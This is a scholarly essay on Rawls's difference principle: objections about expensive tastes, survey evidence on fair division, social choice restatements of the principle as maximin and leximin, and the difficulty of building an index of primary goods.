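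Cohen questions how much practical objections of this kind can prove. He imagines a Ministry of Equality official coming to the door to ask whether the householder is unusually happy today. Such visits would be intolerable, which is a reason to limit how far a state pursues equal welfare. Cohen thinks this does not show that welfare is the wrong thing to equalise, just as the cost of a medicine does not show that it is the wrong treatment.

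Rawls could accept this about surveillance, because his main point is that principles of justice are the public terms on which citizens deal with one another. A measure that citizens could not use to state and assess their claims would not suit such principles, even if a philosopher could show that it tracked something valuable. Cohen and Rawls therefore disagree partly about what a principle of justice is for. If a principle identifies what fairness ideally requires, publicity comes in later as a limit on policy, whereas for Rawls publicity helps determine the principle's content.

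### Tastes that nobody chose

Rawls's remark about foresight and self-discipline fits a man who takes up fine wine at thirty, knowing what it costs, but not someone whose upbringing left him unable to enjoy anything cheap. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, develops this objection by separating three things that "we are responsible for our preferences" could mean.

Saying that we are responsible for our preferences could mean that they came about entirely through factors under our control, which Arneson says is always false. It could also mean that we can change them now, with some effort. In that case the claret drinker loses only part of his claim to compensation. Suppose that other people have a satisfaction of 9, that his is 3, and that with reasonable effort he could raise it to 7 on the same income. He can't ask others to compensate him for the 4 points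 he could gain by adapting, but Arneson's argument still allows him a claim for the remaining 2.

The third meaning is that people identify with their preferences. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had used the example of religion. It would seem absurd for someone to demand compensation for a fundamentalist Protestant upbringing, even if an atheist one would have made life easier. Arneson replies with two tribes that both receive public support and are alike except in their rituals. One uses a drug made from the peyote cactus and the other a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises steeply, members of the first tribe may ask for a larger subsidy without disowning their religion.

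Arneson concludes that egalitarians should aim at *equal opportunity for welfare*. He pictures each person entering adulthood as facing a tree of possible choices and outcomes. Opportunities are equal when the most prudent path has the same expected welfare for everyone, and likewise for the second most prudent path and so on, with allowance for differences in people's ability to find and follow these paths. Someone who then gambles away a fortune or deliberately cultivates a taste for claret has no complaint, but someone who could not help having an expensive taste does have one.

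Cohen also draws the line between choice and luck. He contrasts a man who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market, with a person who needs the same extra money for kidney dialysis. Making other people pay for the shopper would exploit them, whereas the dialysis patient is unlucky. Cohen's proposal, *equal access to advantage*, covers other kinds of advantage as well as welfare, but it treats unchosen tastes in much the same way as Arneson's does.

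Cohen thinks the problem of expensive tastes defeats equality of welfare without supporting primary goods. He also finds Rawls's reply hard to reconcile with what Rawls says about effort. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had denied that hard workers deserve more, partly because the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate family and social background. If so, the self-discipline needed to keep one's tastes cheap seems to depend on the same good fortune.

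The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is closer to Rawls. In two 1981 articles he argued for equality of resources, which he explained with an imaginary auction in which everyone has equal purchasing power. The claret drinker may spend his share on claret, but he has less left for other things because other people want the wine or the land that produces it. Unlike Rawls, Dworkin counts disabilities and lack of talent as shortages of resources. But he treats preferences as belonging to the person, and Cohen objects that this penalises people for unlucky tastes, just as ignoring a disability penalises them for bad luck with their bodies.

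Defenders of Rawls have several answers. The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that a person who cannot form or revise ends sensibly needs medical help to recover that capacity, after which he is responsible for his ends like anyone else. Arneson replies that such treatment may help less than other uses of the same money. He adds that people's ability to choose their ends well varies widely even among those who need no treatment, and that much of this variation is due to luck. He also doubts that people can choose their values at all. For example, a poor peasant can sensibly limit his plans to his family's survival, but his poverty gives him no reason to think great music worthless.

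Another answer concerns the information officials would need to apply Arneson's standard: how satisfied people can expect to be, how they acquired their tastes and how hard it would be to change them. Cohen himself says that with many grumpy people it is very hard to tell whether they are to blame for their grumpiness. Equal opportunity for welfare is therefore even harder to check in public than equal welfare. Arneson claims only that, as far as equality is concerned, a person with an unlucky upbringing has been short-changed. He does not offer compensation as a workable policy.

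Rawlsians can also drop the suggestion that people with expensive tastes have been careless. Holding people responsible for their ends is then a rule for dividing up tasks, and it applies however they came to have those ends. Arneson's example of such a rule is no-fault car insurance, in which all drivers pay into a fund that covers every accident. Careful drivers bear costs they did nothing to cause, but the scheme may still be fair as a whole. Arneson accepts that such rules can be useful, but insists that it is still fairer in itself for people to bear the costs of their own faulty conduct.

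The difference principle makes more sense on this reading. Arneson complains that it transfers income to people who could have earned more and chose not to, such as a talented woman who takes a badly paid job for a good cause. This would be a mistake if Rawls meant that people's shares should reflect their choices. But if he meant only that institutions should provide fair shares of goods and let individuals decide how to use them, the principle does what he intended. Responsibility for ends then follows from the decision to distribute goods, so that decision has to be justified by other arguments, such as those from publicity and from the lack of a shared ranking of lives.

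Arneson later found fault with his own standard as well. He borrows the economist Marc Fleurbaey's case of Bert, who starts with fair opportunities and then rides a motorcycle at high speed without a helmet or insurance. Bert crashes, and a $10,000 operation would save him from a permanent vegetative state. Equal opportunity for welfare gives him no claim to the operation, because he wasted the fair opportunities he had. Arneson thinks society should pay for it and now regards his 1989 proposal as too unforgiving.

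### Dividing grapefruit and avocados

Rawls, Arneson and Cohen all rely to some extent on what seems fair in examples. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked several hundred people to judge one. They had to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980, who had five minutes to answer this one question at the end of their entrance examination.

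In the first version, the men care about the fruit only as a source of a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. If vitamin intake counts as utility, utility maximin gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados produces the largest total, with 1,200 milligrams for Jones and 600 for Smith. In two further versions, Smith's body gets only 20 or 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so he needs more fruit to match Jones's intake.

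The other two versions concern tastes. Jones likes grapefruit and will pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either, or $0.20 in the last version. The numbers are the same as in the first two vitamin questions, so any rule that depends only on utilities, and uses these numbers to represent them, must give the same answers.

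The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division. Smith gets all the avocados except in the first row, and "M" marks the division that utility maximin selects. A dash means the division was not among the printed options.

| Grapefruit for Jones | Needs: Smith 50 mg (163 people) | Needs: Smith 20 mg (146) | Needs: Smith 9.1 mg (52) | Tastes: Smith $0.50 (122) | Tastes: Smith $0.20 (102) |
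|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, with half the avocados | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | – | – | 38 (M) | – | – |
| 4 | – | 82 (M) | – | – | 6 (M) |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 82 (M) | 7 | 6 | 28 (M) | 28 |
| 9 | 8 | – | – | 24 | – |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 |

When Smith's body used the fruit less well, 82 per cent still wanted to give him enough to match Jones's intake. When he merely liked the fruit less, only 6 per cent did. Most respondents evidently thought that the right response to a shortfall in satisfaction depends on its source. This agrees with Rawls's refusal to compensate people for their tastes, and it counts against utility maximin as a general account of what they thought fair. Their willingness to compensate for needs also had limits, since support for equal intake fell to 38 per cent in the version where it left Jones with only 2 grapefruit.

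Yaari and Bar-Hillel also found that utilities could be insufficient to explain people's choices even when both questions concerned needs. They gave 110 people a problem with different vitamins but the same possible combinations of benefit for the two men. The equal outcome of 800 each was chosen by 37 per cent, compared with 82 per cent in the first version. The comparison is imperfect, because a design error had left one of the earlier options off the list.

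The respondents' answers to the tastes versions are harder to interpret. Few gave each man half of each fruit, but that division wastes avocados on someone who detests them. The most popular answer gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which maximises total satisfaction. The two men would also reach this division in a competitive market if each started with half of everything, a procedure close to Dworkin's auction. A respondent could therefore have chosen it to maximise satisfaction or because it respects equal shares of goods.

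Rawls would not have expected his index to settle how to divide fruit, because he intended it for a society's basic institutions. But he did think that the shares produced by a theory of justice should roughly fit people's considered judgements, so surveys have some relevance for him. These answers were quick and came mainly from young, native-born Israelis who may have treated the question as part of the examination. Yaari and Bar-Hillel report that older and more expert audiences usually answered in much the same way. Even so, agreement among respondents shows what they believe to be just, and a widely shared belief about justice can be wrong.

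The questions also leave out how Jones and Smith acquired their tastes, so the results cannot settle the dispute between Rawls and critics such as Arneson and Cohen. Respondents who refused to compensate Smith may have thought tastes never justify a claim, or assumed he could learn to like fruit more.

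## How social choice theory restated the principle in utilities

Arrow restated the difference principle in utilities within two years of Rawls's book. His 1973 review introduces the principle as "maximizing the welfare at its minimum level". He then writes it as a formula, in which society should maximise min *u*ᵢ, the lowest utility anyone has. Three pages later, he presents primary goods as a way to avoid comparing people's satisfaction directly. Arrow compares this to the utilitarian habit of assuming that everyone has the same utility function. He adds that if a single primary good could settle comparisons for Rawls, it could also settle them for someone who adds up utilities.

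Arrow therefore treats the index as a substitute for information about satisfaction. Later in the review he writes that Rawls, Bentham and he would all agree that "justice should reflect individual satisfactions". Rawls denied this in his 1982 essay.

One of Arrow's objections also depends on measuring how well off people are by their satisfaction. He imagines medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin would apparently require these procedures, because it puts any benefit to the worst off ahead of any loss to others who remain better off. If the index measures income instead, the patients may not be the worst off, and impoverishing everyone else would lower the lowest index. Rawls avoids Arrow's conclusion this way only because he had set special medical needs aside, so his principle does not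 say how much treatment the patients should get.

### Maximin as the limit of average utility

Arrow also argues that maximin is an extreme form of the utilitarianism that Rawls opposed. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had each imagined someone with an equal chance of being any member of society. Such a person would choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the members. Rawls objected that this assumes indifference to risk. Arrow replies that the utility numbers already reflect the person's attitude to risk.

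Arrow begins with a person's preferences between certain outcomes. These only rank the outcomes, so if positive numbers *U* represent them, any increasing function of *U* does too. The person's choices between gambles then determine which of these functions has the expected value he or she maximises. Arrow supposes that it is −*U*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is positive and is higher for people more averse to risk. Someone facing an even chance of 4 or 20 would accept as little as 6.67 for certain instead if *a* is 1, and as little as 4.29 if *a* is 10.

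With an equal chance of being each of *n* people, the value of a policy (leaving out the constant 1/*n*) is

*V* = −(*U*₁⁻ᵃ + … + *U*ₙ⁻ᵃ).

Any increasing function of *V* ranks policies in the same order, so Arrow can replace *V* with

*W* = (*U*₁⁻ᵃ + … + *U*ₙ⁻ᵃ)^(−1/*a*).

As *a* grows, *W* approaches the lowest of the numbers *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ. The table shows this for two policies in a society of two people.

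| *a* | *W* for utilities of 4 and 20 | *W* for utilities of 5 and 6 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.73 | 4 and 20 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 3.84 | 4 and 20 |
| 3 | 3.99 | 4.29 | 5 and 6 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 5 and 6 |
| 50 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5 and 6 |

Factoring the lowest utility, 5, out of the bracket in the second policy shows why. *W* is then 5 × (1 + (5/6)ᵃ)^(−1/*a*). Raising 5/6 to a high power brings it close to zero, which leaves 5. In a larger society, the terms for everyone above the minimum shrink in the same way. Blackorby and Bossert describe a similar family of rules, which add up −*e*^(−γ*u*) for each person. These rules approach the sum of utilities as γ falls to zero and maximin as γ grows without limit, and they also work with negative utilities.

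Arrow concludes that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism, not opposed to it. However, the formula does not become maximin at any finite *a*. Even when *a* is 10, it ranks utilities of 4.9 and 20 above 5 and 5, so a large gain for one person still outweighs a small loss for the worst off. Arrow also grants Rawls's point that different people may have different utility functions, in which case they would not all be maximising the same sum. The argument relies on fear of risk to reach maximin, and Rawls later said that such fear could not justify the difference principle on its own.

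### Ranking lists of numbers

Economists had another reason to take an interest in maximin, which offered a way to avoid an impossibility theorem Arrow had proved in 1951. The theorem concerns rules that rank social states using only each person's order of preference, with no comparisons between people. Any such rule that ranks one state above another when everyone prefers it, and meets a few other modest conditions, makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Sen showed in 1970 that using cardinal utilities does not avoid this result if people's utilities still cannot be compared. Comparing people's levels of utility can avoid it, and maximin requires no other information.

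D'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985) surveys the results that followed. They use a framework that Sen introduced in 1970. It starts from a *profile*, a table of each person's utility in each possible social state. A rule converts each profile into a ranking of the states. *Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work for every logically possible profile. *Independence* requires the ranking of two states to depend only on people's utilities in those two states. *Pareto indifference* requires two states to rank equally if each person has the same utility in both.

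If there are at least three possible states, these conditions together imply welfarism, so the rule must rank states by their utility numbers alone. D'Aspremont shows how much this excludes with an example of Sen's, in which two quite different choices have the same utility numbers.

| Tax case | Motorcycle case | Rich person's utility | Poor person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | The rider passes by | 10 | 4 |
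| Redistributive tax | The rider falls into a ditch | 8 | 7 |

In the motorcycle case, a cheerful rider takes the place of the rich person, and a morose pedestrian takes the place of the poor person. The pedestrian did nothing to cause the accident but thoroughly enjoys it. A rule that meets the three conditions must rank the tax above no redistribution if and only if it ranks the accident above the safe ride.

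The proof uses a third profile, which unrestricted domain allows. In this profile, no redistribution and the safe ride both give utilities of 10 and 4, while the tax and the accident both give 8 and 7. By Pareto indifference, no redistribution ranks equal to the safe ride, and the tax ranks equal to the accident. The rule must therefore rank the tax against no redistribution in the same way as it ranks the accident against the safe ride. By independence, each ranking must also hold in its original profile, since people's utilities in the two states being compared are the same there.

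The tax and the accident are both improvements under utility maximin, because each raises the lowest utility from 4 to 7. An index of primary goods distinguishes them, because the tax gives the poor person more income, while the pedestrian gains no primary goods from watching someone fall off a motorcycle.

### From two people to leximin

A rule that compares only levels of utility must give the same ranking when we apply one increasing function to everyone's utility. D'Aspremont calls this condition *co-ordinality*, and few rules satisfy it. Blackorby and Bossert add three conditions: a list of utilities is better if everyone's utility is higher, exchanging two people's utilities makes no difference (*anonymity*), and small changes in utilities do not cause jumps in the ranking. The rule must then always compare lists by the utility at the same rank. In a society of three, it must maximise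 the lowest, the middle or the highest utility. The first of these rules is maximin, and choosing between the three requires a condition about equality.

The usual derivations of leximin combine such a condition with a dominance principle that the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed in 1966. Under this principle, we may reorder the numbers in one list before comparing it with another. The first list is at least as good as the second if each of its numbers is then at least as high as the matching number in the second, and it is better if at least one is also higher. Utilities of 5 and 8 are therefore better than 7 and 5, which we can reorder as 5 and 7. The principle is equivalent to anonymity together with the strong Pareto principle.

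The economist Peter Hammond supplied the condition about equality, generalising an axiom that Sen had proposed in 1973 for the distribution of income. Suppose two lists, *u* and *v*, differ only in the numbers of persons *i* and *j*, and that

*v*ᵢ < *u*ᵢ < *u*ⱼ < *v*ⱼ.

*Hammond equity* applies to two lists of utilities, *u* and *v*, that differ only for two people, *i* and *j*. Person *i* is worse off than *j* in both lists, but *i* has more utility in *u* than in *v*, and *j* has less. Under this principle, *u* is at least as good as *v*, however little *i* gains and however much *j* loses.

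For two people, these conditions are enough to prove leximin. Anonymity lets us write the lower number first in each list, so that *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂) and *v* = (*v*₁, *v*₂). The proof has three cases.

1. If *u*₁ = *v*₁, the strong Pareto principle favours the list with the higher second number. If the second numbers are also equal, so are the lists.
2. If *u*₁ > *v*₁ and *u*₂ ≥ *v*₂, then *u* is better by the strong Pareto principle.
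3. If *u*₁ > *v*₁ but *u*₂ < *v*₂, choose two numbers with *v*₁ < *w*₁ < *w*₂ < *u*₁. The list *u* is better than *w*, because both its numbers are higher. The list *w* is at least as good as *v* by Hammond equity, because both its numbers lie between those of *v*. So *u* is better than *v*.

Under leximin, the list with the higher lowest number always wins, and the other number matters only when the lowest numbers tie. To compare (2, 3) with (1, 10), the proof could use (1.2, 1.8) as the intermediate list. Hammond equity ranks (1.2, 1.8) at least as high as (1, 10), although one person gains 0.2 and the other loses 8.2, so accepting this ranking means accepting nearly everything that makes leximin controversial.

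D'Aspremont proves that, for any number of people, a ranking is leximin if and only if it satisfies the strong Pareto principle, anonymity and Hammond equity. The step from two people to many comes from a theorem that Sen published in 1977. Sen discusses a compromise that would apply leximin only when exactly two people's interests conflict, so that one person's small gain need not outweigh the losses of millions. He reports that it fails because, given unrestricted domain and independence, leximin for two people entails leximin for everyone.

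An example with three people shows how this happens. Their utilities start at (1, 10, 10). Moving to (1.4, 3, 10) affects only the first two people and helps the worse off of them, so it is an improvement under two-person leximin. Moving from there to (1.8, 3, 3) affects only the first and third people and is an improvement for the same reason. Moving to (2, 3, 3) is then an improvement by the strong Pareto principle. Overall, the worst-off person has gained 1 unit and the other two have lost 7 each. The same argument works for a million better-off people, using a million smaller steps.

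According to Rawls, Hammond and Steven Strasnick independently proved the leximin theorem in 1974. Both published in 1976, under titles that include "Rawls' Difference Principle". Arrow discussed their theorem in a 1977 paper on comparisons by "extended sympathy".

In the same year, d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived leximin without Hammond equity. They used co-ordinality and *separability*, which says that people with the same utility in both lists should not affect how the lists rank. Under co-ordinality, a ranking can depend only on comparisons of utility levels, not on the sizes of gains and losses. Suppose a ranking places (2, 3) above (1, 10). An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 3 and 10 into 1, 8, 9 and 10, so the ranking must also place (8, 9) above (1, 10). Moving from (1, 10) to (2, 3) gives the worse-off person 1 unit and takes 7 from the better-off person, while moving to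 (8, 9) gives 7 and takes 1.

If separability, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle also hold, either every equalising change of this kind is an improvement or every one makes things worse. The resulting rule is leximin in the first case and leximax, which gives priority to the best off, in the second. D'Aspremont and Gevers excluded leximax with *minimal equity*, which requires only that at least one such change does not make things worse.

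### Why utilities were convenient

These proofs need one comparable number per person, and they work whatever the number stands for. Economists already used utility to explain what consumers buy, so they already had most of the apparatus. To use an index of primary goods, they would first have had to choose the goods and their weights. D'Aspremont says that Rawls's theory seems opposed to a purely welfarist approach, but he still uses "difference principle" for the rule that one list of utilities is better than another if its lowest utility is higher. In his framework, primary goods can be part of the description of a social state, and utility measures how good that state is for each person.

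The common framework also let economists compare Rawls with the utilitarians axiom by axiom. D'Aspremont calls one result disturbing. Leximin and the sum of utilities both satisfy the strong Pareto principle, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. Adding the assumption that only levels are comparable gives leximin, while adding the assumption that only gains and losses are comparable gives the sum. The whole difference between the two rules can therefore come from an assumption about what we can measure, although Rawls's own dispute with the utilitarians is not about measurement.

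### "Rawlsian" income taxes

Economists soon applied the restated rule to income tax. In the kind of model Arrow describes, people differ in how much they can produce in an hour, work reduces their satisfaction, and a tax on the more productive pays for transfers to the less productive. If the rate is too high, people work so much less that revenue falls. In 1971 James Mirrlees had studied which tax would maximise the sum of utilities, and Arrow reports that Anthony Atkinson, Edmund Phelps and Eytan Sheshinski were analysing "the Rawls criterion" along similar lines. Under Arrow's version of the criterion, the best tax maximises the utility of the worst-off person, and that utility depends on effort as well as income.

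A small model shows how maximising the lowest utility differs from maximising the lowest income. A cleaner produces 5 units of income in each five-hour block of work, and an engineer produces 10. Each person's utility is their income minus half the square of the number of blocks they work. The government taxes all earnings at one rate and divides the revenue equally between the two. Each person works until the effort of another block would lower their utility by as much as the after-tax earnings would raise it.

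| | 20 per cent tax | 40 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to each person | 10 | 15 |
| Cleaner's weekly hours | 20 | 15 |
| Cleaner's income, including the grant | 26 | 24 |
| Cleaner's utility | 18 | 19.5 |
| Engineer's income, including the grant | 74 | 51 |
| Engineer's utility | 42 | 33 |

The cleaner has less income and less utility than the engineer at both tax rates. Maximin applied to utility selects the 40 per cent tax, because the cleaner's shorter hours under that tax more than make up for the lower income. Maximin applied to income selects the 20 per cent tax.

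The measures would agree if the worst-off person could not work, because that person's income and utility would both depend only on the grant. The best tax would then be the one that raises the most revenue. Adding leisure to the index, as Rawls allowed in 2001, could also bring the measures closer to agreement. But the index would give an hour of leisure the same value for everyone, while the utility of that hour depends on how much each person dislikes working.

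Rawls saw value in the economists' work on taxation. In 1982 he recommended a diagram in Phelps's 1973 paper as fuller and more instructive than the one in his own book.

### Rawls's footnote

Rawls answered the restatement in footnote 15 of his 1982 essay, where he called interpreting the difference principle as maximin utility "a serious misunderstanding from a philosophical standpoint". He added that this need not affect the principle's use in economics or social choice theory, provided that the index of primary goods, or people's preferences for these goods, can be assumed to have the properties those uses require.

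The footnote is from a passage where Rawls contrasts his view with "co-ordinal utilitarianism", which relies only on comparisons of people's levels of satisfaction. He classes this as a form of utilitarianism because it treats the satisfaction of desire as the only rational good. Economists who replace the sum of utilities with the lowest utility therefore come no closer to Rawls on the point he cares about most.

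Rawls does not check whether the index has the required properties. To check, we can assume that an acceptable index exists, that the numbers in the lists are its values, and that each entry stands for a representative position instead of a person. Comparing levels is then easier than with utilities, because the same formula applies to everyone.

Unrestricted domain is harder to carry over to an index of primary goods. The same tax law can give people very different utilities depending on what they want, so it makes sense to ask for a rule that works for every possible utility profile. But a full description of a social state already includes how much income and authority each position has. Once we fix the formula for the index, the state determines its index values. There is then only one profile, so independence, which links different profiles, has no effect.

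Economists have proved versions of the theorems for a single profile. D'Aspremont reports that these require enough social states for every combination of numbers to occur in some state. They also require neutrality, which means that two pairs of states with the same numbers must rank in the same way. Conceivable distributions of income could supply the combinations. But Rawls's principle compares workable institutions, under which the prospects of different groups depend on each other, so many combinations may not be achievable. The proof for two people used (1.2, 1.8) to connect (2, 3) with (1, 10). If no workable economy produces (1.2, 1.8), the proof relies on a judgement about a society that could not exist.

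Rawls's alternative is to use people's preferences for primary goods, which would again allow different profiles for the same state. People may also weigh income and authority differently, and then a common formula no longer guarantees that their numbers are comparable.

Neutrality also needs a different defence when it is applied to the index of primary goods. Blackorby and Bossert defend Pareto indifference on the ground that a better state should be better for someone. This defence does not apply to the index, because two states can have the same index values even though everyone prefers one of them. Rawls could say instead that the index contains everything relevant to social and economic inequality, but that would be true only among societies that already secure the basic liberties and fair opportunity. Among those societies, neutrality is easier to accept for the index than for utilities,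 since the index does not count the pedestrian's pleasure at the accident.

If we apply the strong Pareto principle to the index of primary goods, raising one position's index is an improvement as long as no other position's index falls. This fits Rawls's view that citizens need primary goods and that more of them is normally useful. But this version of the principle no longer requires us to respect what people prefer, and it can conflict with the usual Pareto principle.

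Anonymity fits Rawls's theory in one respect, since "the least advantaged" means whoever is lowest under each set of institutions. But the theorems assume a fixed list of people, while the number of positions depends on how we divide society. Suppose farm labourers have 10 and factory workers 20 under one scheme, while farm labourers have 30 and factory workers 10 under another. Leximin ranks the second scheme higher, because the lowest numbers tie and 30 is higher than 20. If we split the factory workers into textile workers and steelworkers, the lists become (10, 20, 20) and (30, 10, 10). The second-lowest numbers are then 20 and 10, so leximin ranks the first scheme higher. Maximin gives a tie in both cases, which is a practical reason for Rawls to prefer it.

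Co-ordinality loses most of its usual justification when the index measures primary goods. Economists adopt it when they believe they can tell who is more satisfied but not by how much. With income, an official can calculate that one group gains 1,000 and another loses 7,000, so ignorance cannot be the reason for ignoring the difference. A more complex index might contain only ordinal information if it records only which bundles of goods the workers' representative would prefer. But Rawls himself proposed averaging over the lowest group, and averages are not co-ordinal. In the earlier example, a change from 10, 15 and 20 to 8, 18 and 22 raised the group's average. If we replace each number *g* with −1/*g*, an increasing function, the average falls from −0.072 to −0.075.

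Without co-ordinality, d'Aspremont and Gevers's derivation fails, and leximin has to be justified by Hammond equity instead. That condition is more attractive when applied to primary goods than to utilities, because it then no longer favours the transfer to Arrow's claret drinker. Rawls can also support it with his argument from reciprocity.

But this is an argument for giving priority to the worst-off position, which Hammond equity already assumes whenever two positions conflict. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts that priority for two positions, along with the other conditions, must accept it for any number, but it gives no reason to accept it for two.

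## Combining several goods into one index

The theorems about leximin assume a single number for each position. Rawls's index has to combine at least two goods, money and the powers of office, into that number. Until someone decides how much each good counts, it may be impossible to identify the people the difference principle is supposed to benefit.

### Two candidates for the lowest position

Suppose the two lowest groups in a society are miners, who have an income of 10 and powers of 2, and clerks, who have an income of 6 and powers of 5. If the index simply adds the two figures, the miners have 12 and the clerks 11, so the clerks are worse off. If powers count double, the miners have 14 and the clerks 16, so the miners are worse off.

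Now suppose the government can afford to add 2 to the income of one group but not both.

| | Miners and clerks, equal weights | Lowest | Miners and clerks, powers doubled | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pay rise | 12 and 11 | 11 | 14 and 16 | 14 |
| Pay rise for miners | 14 and 11 | 11 | 16 and 16 | 16 |
| Pay rise for clerks | 12 and 13 | 12 | 14 and 18 | 14 |

Under primary-goods maximin, the money goes to the clerks if the two goods have equal weights and to the miners if powers count double. The recipient changes when the weight on powers is 4/3, where 10 + 2*w* equals 6 + 5*w*. The weights matter here because each group has more of one good. In the earlier example of workers and managers, the managers had more of both goods, so the workers were the lowest group with any weights.

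Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If an official grades powers on a scale with twice as many steps, the miners have 4 and the clerks 10. Adding these figures to their incomes gives 14 and 16, the same totals as counting powers double on the old scale.

Multiplying the goods instead of adding them removes this problem, since doubling the scale for powers doubles both products. The miners then score 20 and the clerks 30. But income and powers need not count equally in the product. If we square income first, the miners score 200 and the clerks 180, so the clerks are the worse-off group again. The formula must therefore be justified, as the weights must.

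### Arrow's two comments

In his 1973 review, Arrow wrote that with more than one primary good, weighing the goods against each other is an index-number problem, and that solving it is "in principle as difficult" as comparing satisfaction between people. He added that if Rawls could solve the problem of comparing people by reducing everything to one good, a utilitarian could do the same.

Economists face the index-number problem when they measure inflation. If the price of bread doubles while the price of telephones halves, whether the cost of living has risen depends on how much weight each good gets, and poor and rich households would weight them differently. Arrow claims that weighing income against authority is as hard as finding out whether Ann is more satisfied than Ben.

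By Arrow's own standards, weighing goods for one person seems to be a different problem from comparing two people's satisfaction. He holds that a person's choices are our only evidence about their utility. Someone who turns down a clerk's job to stay in the mine gives us evidence about how he weighs income against powers, but no choice Ann makes for herself shows that she is more satisfied than Ben. Weighing goods for one person therefore requires only an ordinary preference ordering, which Arrow accepts as meaningful.

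Rawls sets the weights by asking what the representative of the least advantaged would rationally prefer, but in this example we need the weights to find out who the least advantaged are. Suppose the miners would give powers a weight of 1 and the clerks would give them a weight of 2. If we start by treating the miners as lowest and adopt their weight, the clerks turn out to be lowest. Adopting the clerks' weight then makes the miners lowest again.

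If the two groups' weights are swapped, the method can give either of two answers, depending on which group we consult first. Miners who count powers double will find that miners are the lowest group, and clerks who count the goods equally will find that clerks are. The method works if both groups would set the weight of powers on the same side of 4/3, but Rawls gives no reason to expect that they would.

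Members of one group may also disagree among themselves. In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey calls Rawls's appeal to a representative person vague and says it seems to involve a kind of averaging. If half the miners would give powers a weight of 1 and the other half would give them a weight of 3, the average is 2, which none of the miners would choose.

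Rawls can reply that the representative is a standard citizen with the two moral powers, and that the index reflects what citizens owe one another, whatever their individual tastes. The weights must then be settled by moral argument. This may be hard, but unlike comparing minds, it doesn't require discovering hidden facts about anyone's experience. Arrow is therefore right in his first comment that using primary goods still requires a disputable judgement, but wrong if he means that it is the same kind of judgement.

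Arrow is right that if income were the only primary good, a utilitarian could assume that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income, and then add up the results. But a utilitarian would use income only as evidence of satisfaction, and would have to correct the figures on learning that someone, such as Arrow's haemophiliac, gets much less satisfaction from the same income. Rawls doesn't use income as evidence of satisfaction, so he has no such reason to correct them.

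Arrow himself added a qualification. Because maximin requires only level comparisons, Rawls's system is "epistemologically less demanding" than one that adds up utilities.

When there are several goods, we can also sometimes tell which group is worse off without knowing the exact weights. To decide between the miners and the clerks, we only need to know whether the weight of powers is above or below 4/3. People who would set it at 1.5 and people who would set it at 15 can agree that the miners are worse off.

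### Goods in the place of voters

In 1978, the economist Charles Plott published *Rawls's Theory of Justice: An Impossibility Result*. One way to reach such a result for the index is to take Arrow's 1951 theorem about voters with different rankings and replace the voters with goods. The miners rank above the clerks in income but below them in powers, and the index has to combine these rankings into one.

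A majority rule shows how combining goods into an index can go wrong. Suppose the index covers income, powers and the social bases of self-respect, and ranks one group above another if the first has more of at least two of these goods.

| | Income | Powers | Social bases of self-respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Builders | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nurses | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The drivers have more income and self-respect than the builders, the builders have more income and powers than the nurses, and the nurses have more powers and self-respect than the drivers. Each group ranks above one of the others and below the other, so no group is lowest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Kenneth May used the same mechanism in 1954 to explain why individuals' preferences are sometimes cyclic.

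A philosopher might object that Arrow's theorem does not apply to goods as it does to voters. The theorem concerns rules that work for every possible combination of rankings, and voters can change how they rank the options. Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that moral criteria cannot change their rankings, because a criterion ranks any given options in just one way. Her point carries over to income, since an income of 10 always ranks above an income of 6. A rule for combining goods therefore does not have to cover the reverse ranking.

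This objection does not remove the difficulty, because one can prove a similar result without changing any of the rankings. Suppose the index ranks all combinations of income and powers consistently, treats more of both as better, and considers only which position has more of each good, not how much more. It must then treat all comparisons with the same pattern alike. The index can rank the miners' bundle, (10, 2), above the clerks' bundle, (6, 5), below it, or equal to it.

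1. If (10, 2) ranks higher, the position with more income must rank higher in every conflict of this kind. An income of 6.01 with no powers would beat an income of 6 with powers of 1,000.
2. If (6, 5) ranks higher, the position with more powers must always rank higher, however little it earns.
3. If the two bundles tie, (6, 5) must also tie with (11, 3), since the pattern is the same. So (10, 2) ties with (11, 3), which is impossible because (11, 3) has more of both goods.

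One good must therefore decide the ranking whenever the goods conflict. With three or more goods, Arrow's reasoning leads to the same conclusion, provided that every combination of amounts can occur. If we also assume that more of any one good is an improvement when the others stay the same, the goods must form a strict order of priority. The second good then matters only when positions have equal amounts of the first, the third only when they have equal amounts of the first two, and so on. An index can meet these conditions, but only by giving the goods very unequal roles.

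Rawls accepts an order of this kind between liberty and income. He has no reason to accept one between income and the powers of office, since a rational worker would give up a little pay for a large say in running the firm, and would give up a little of that say for a large raise.

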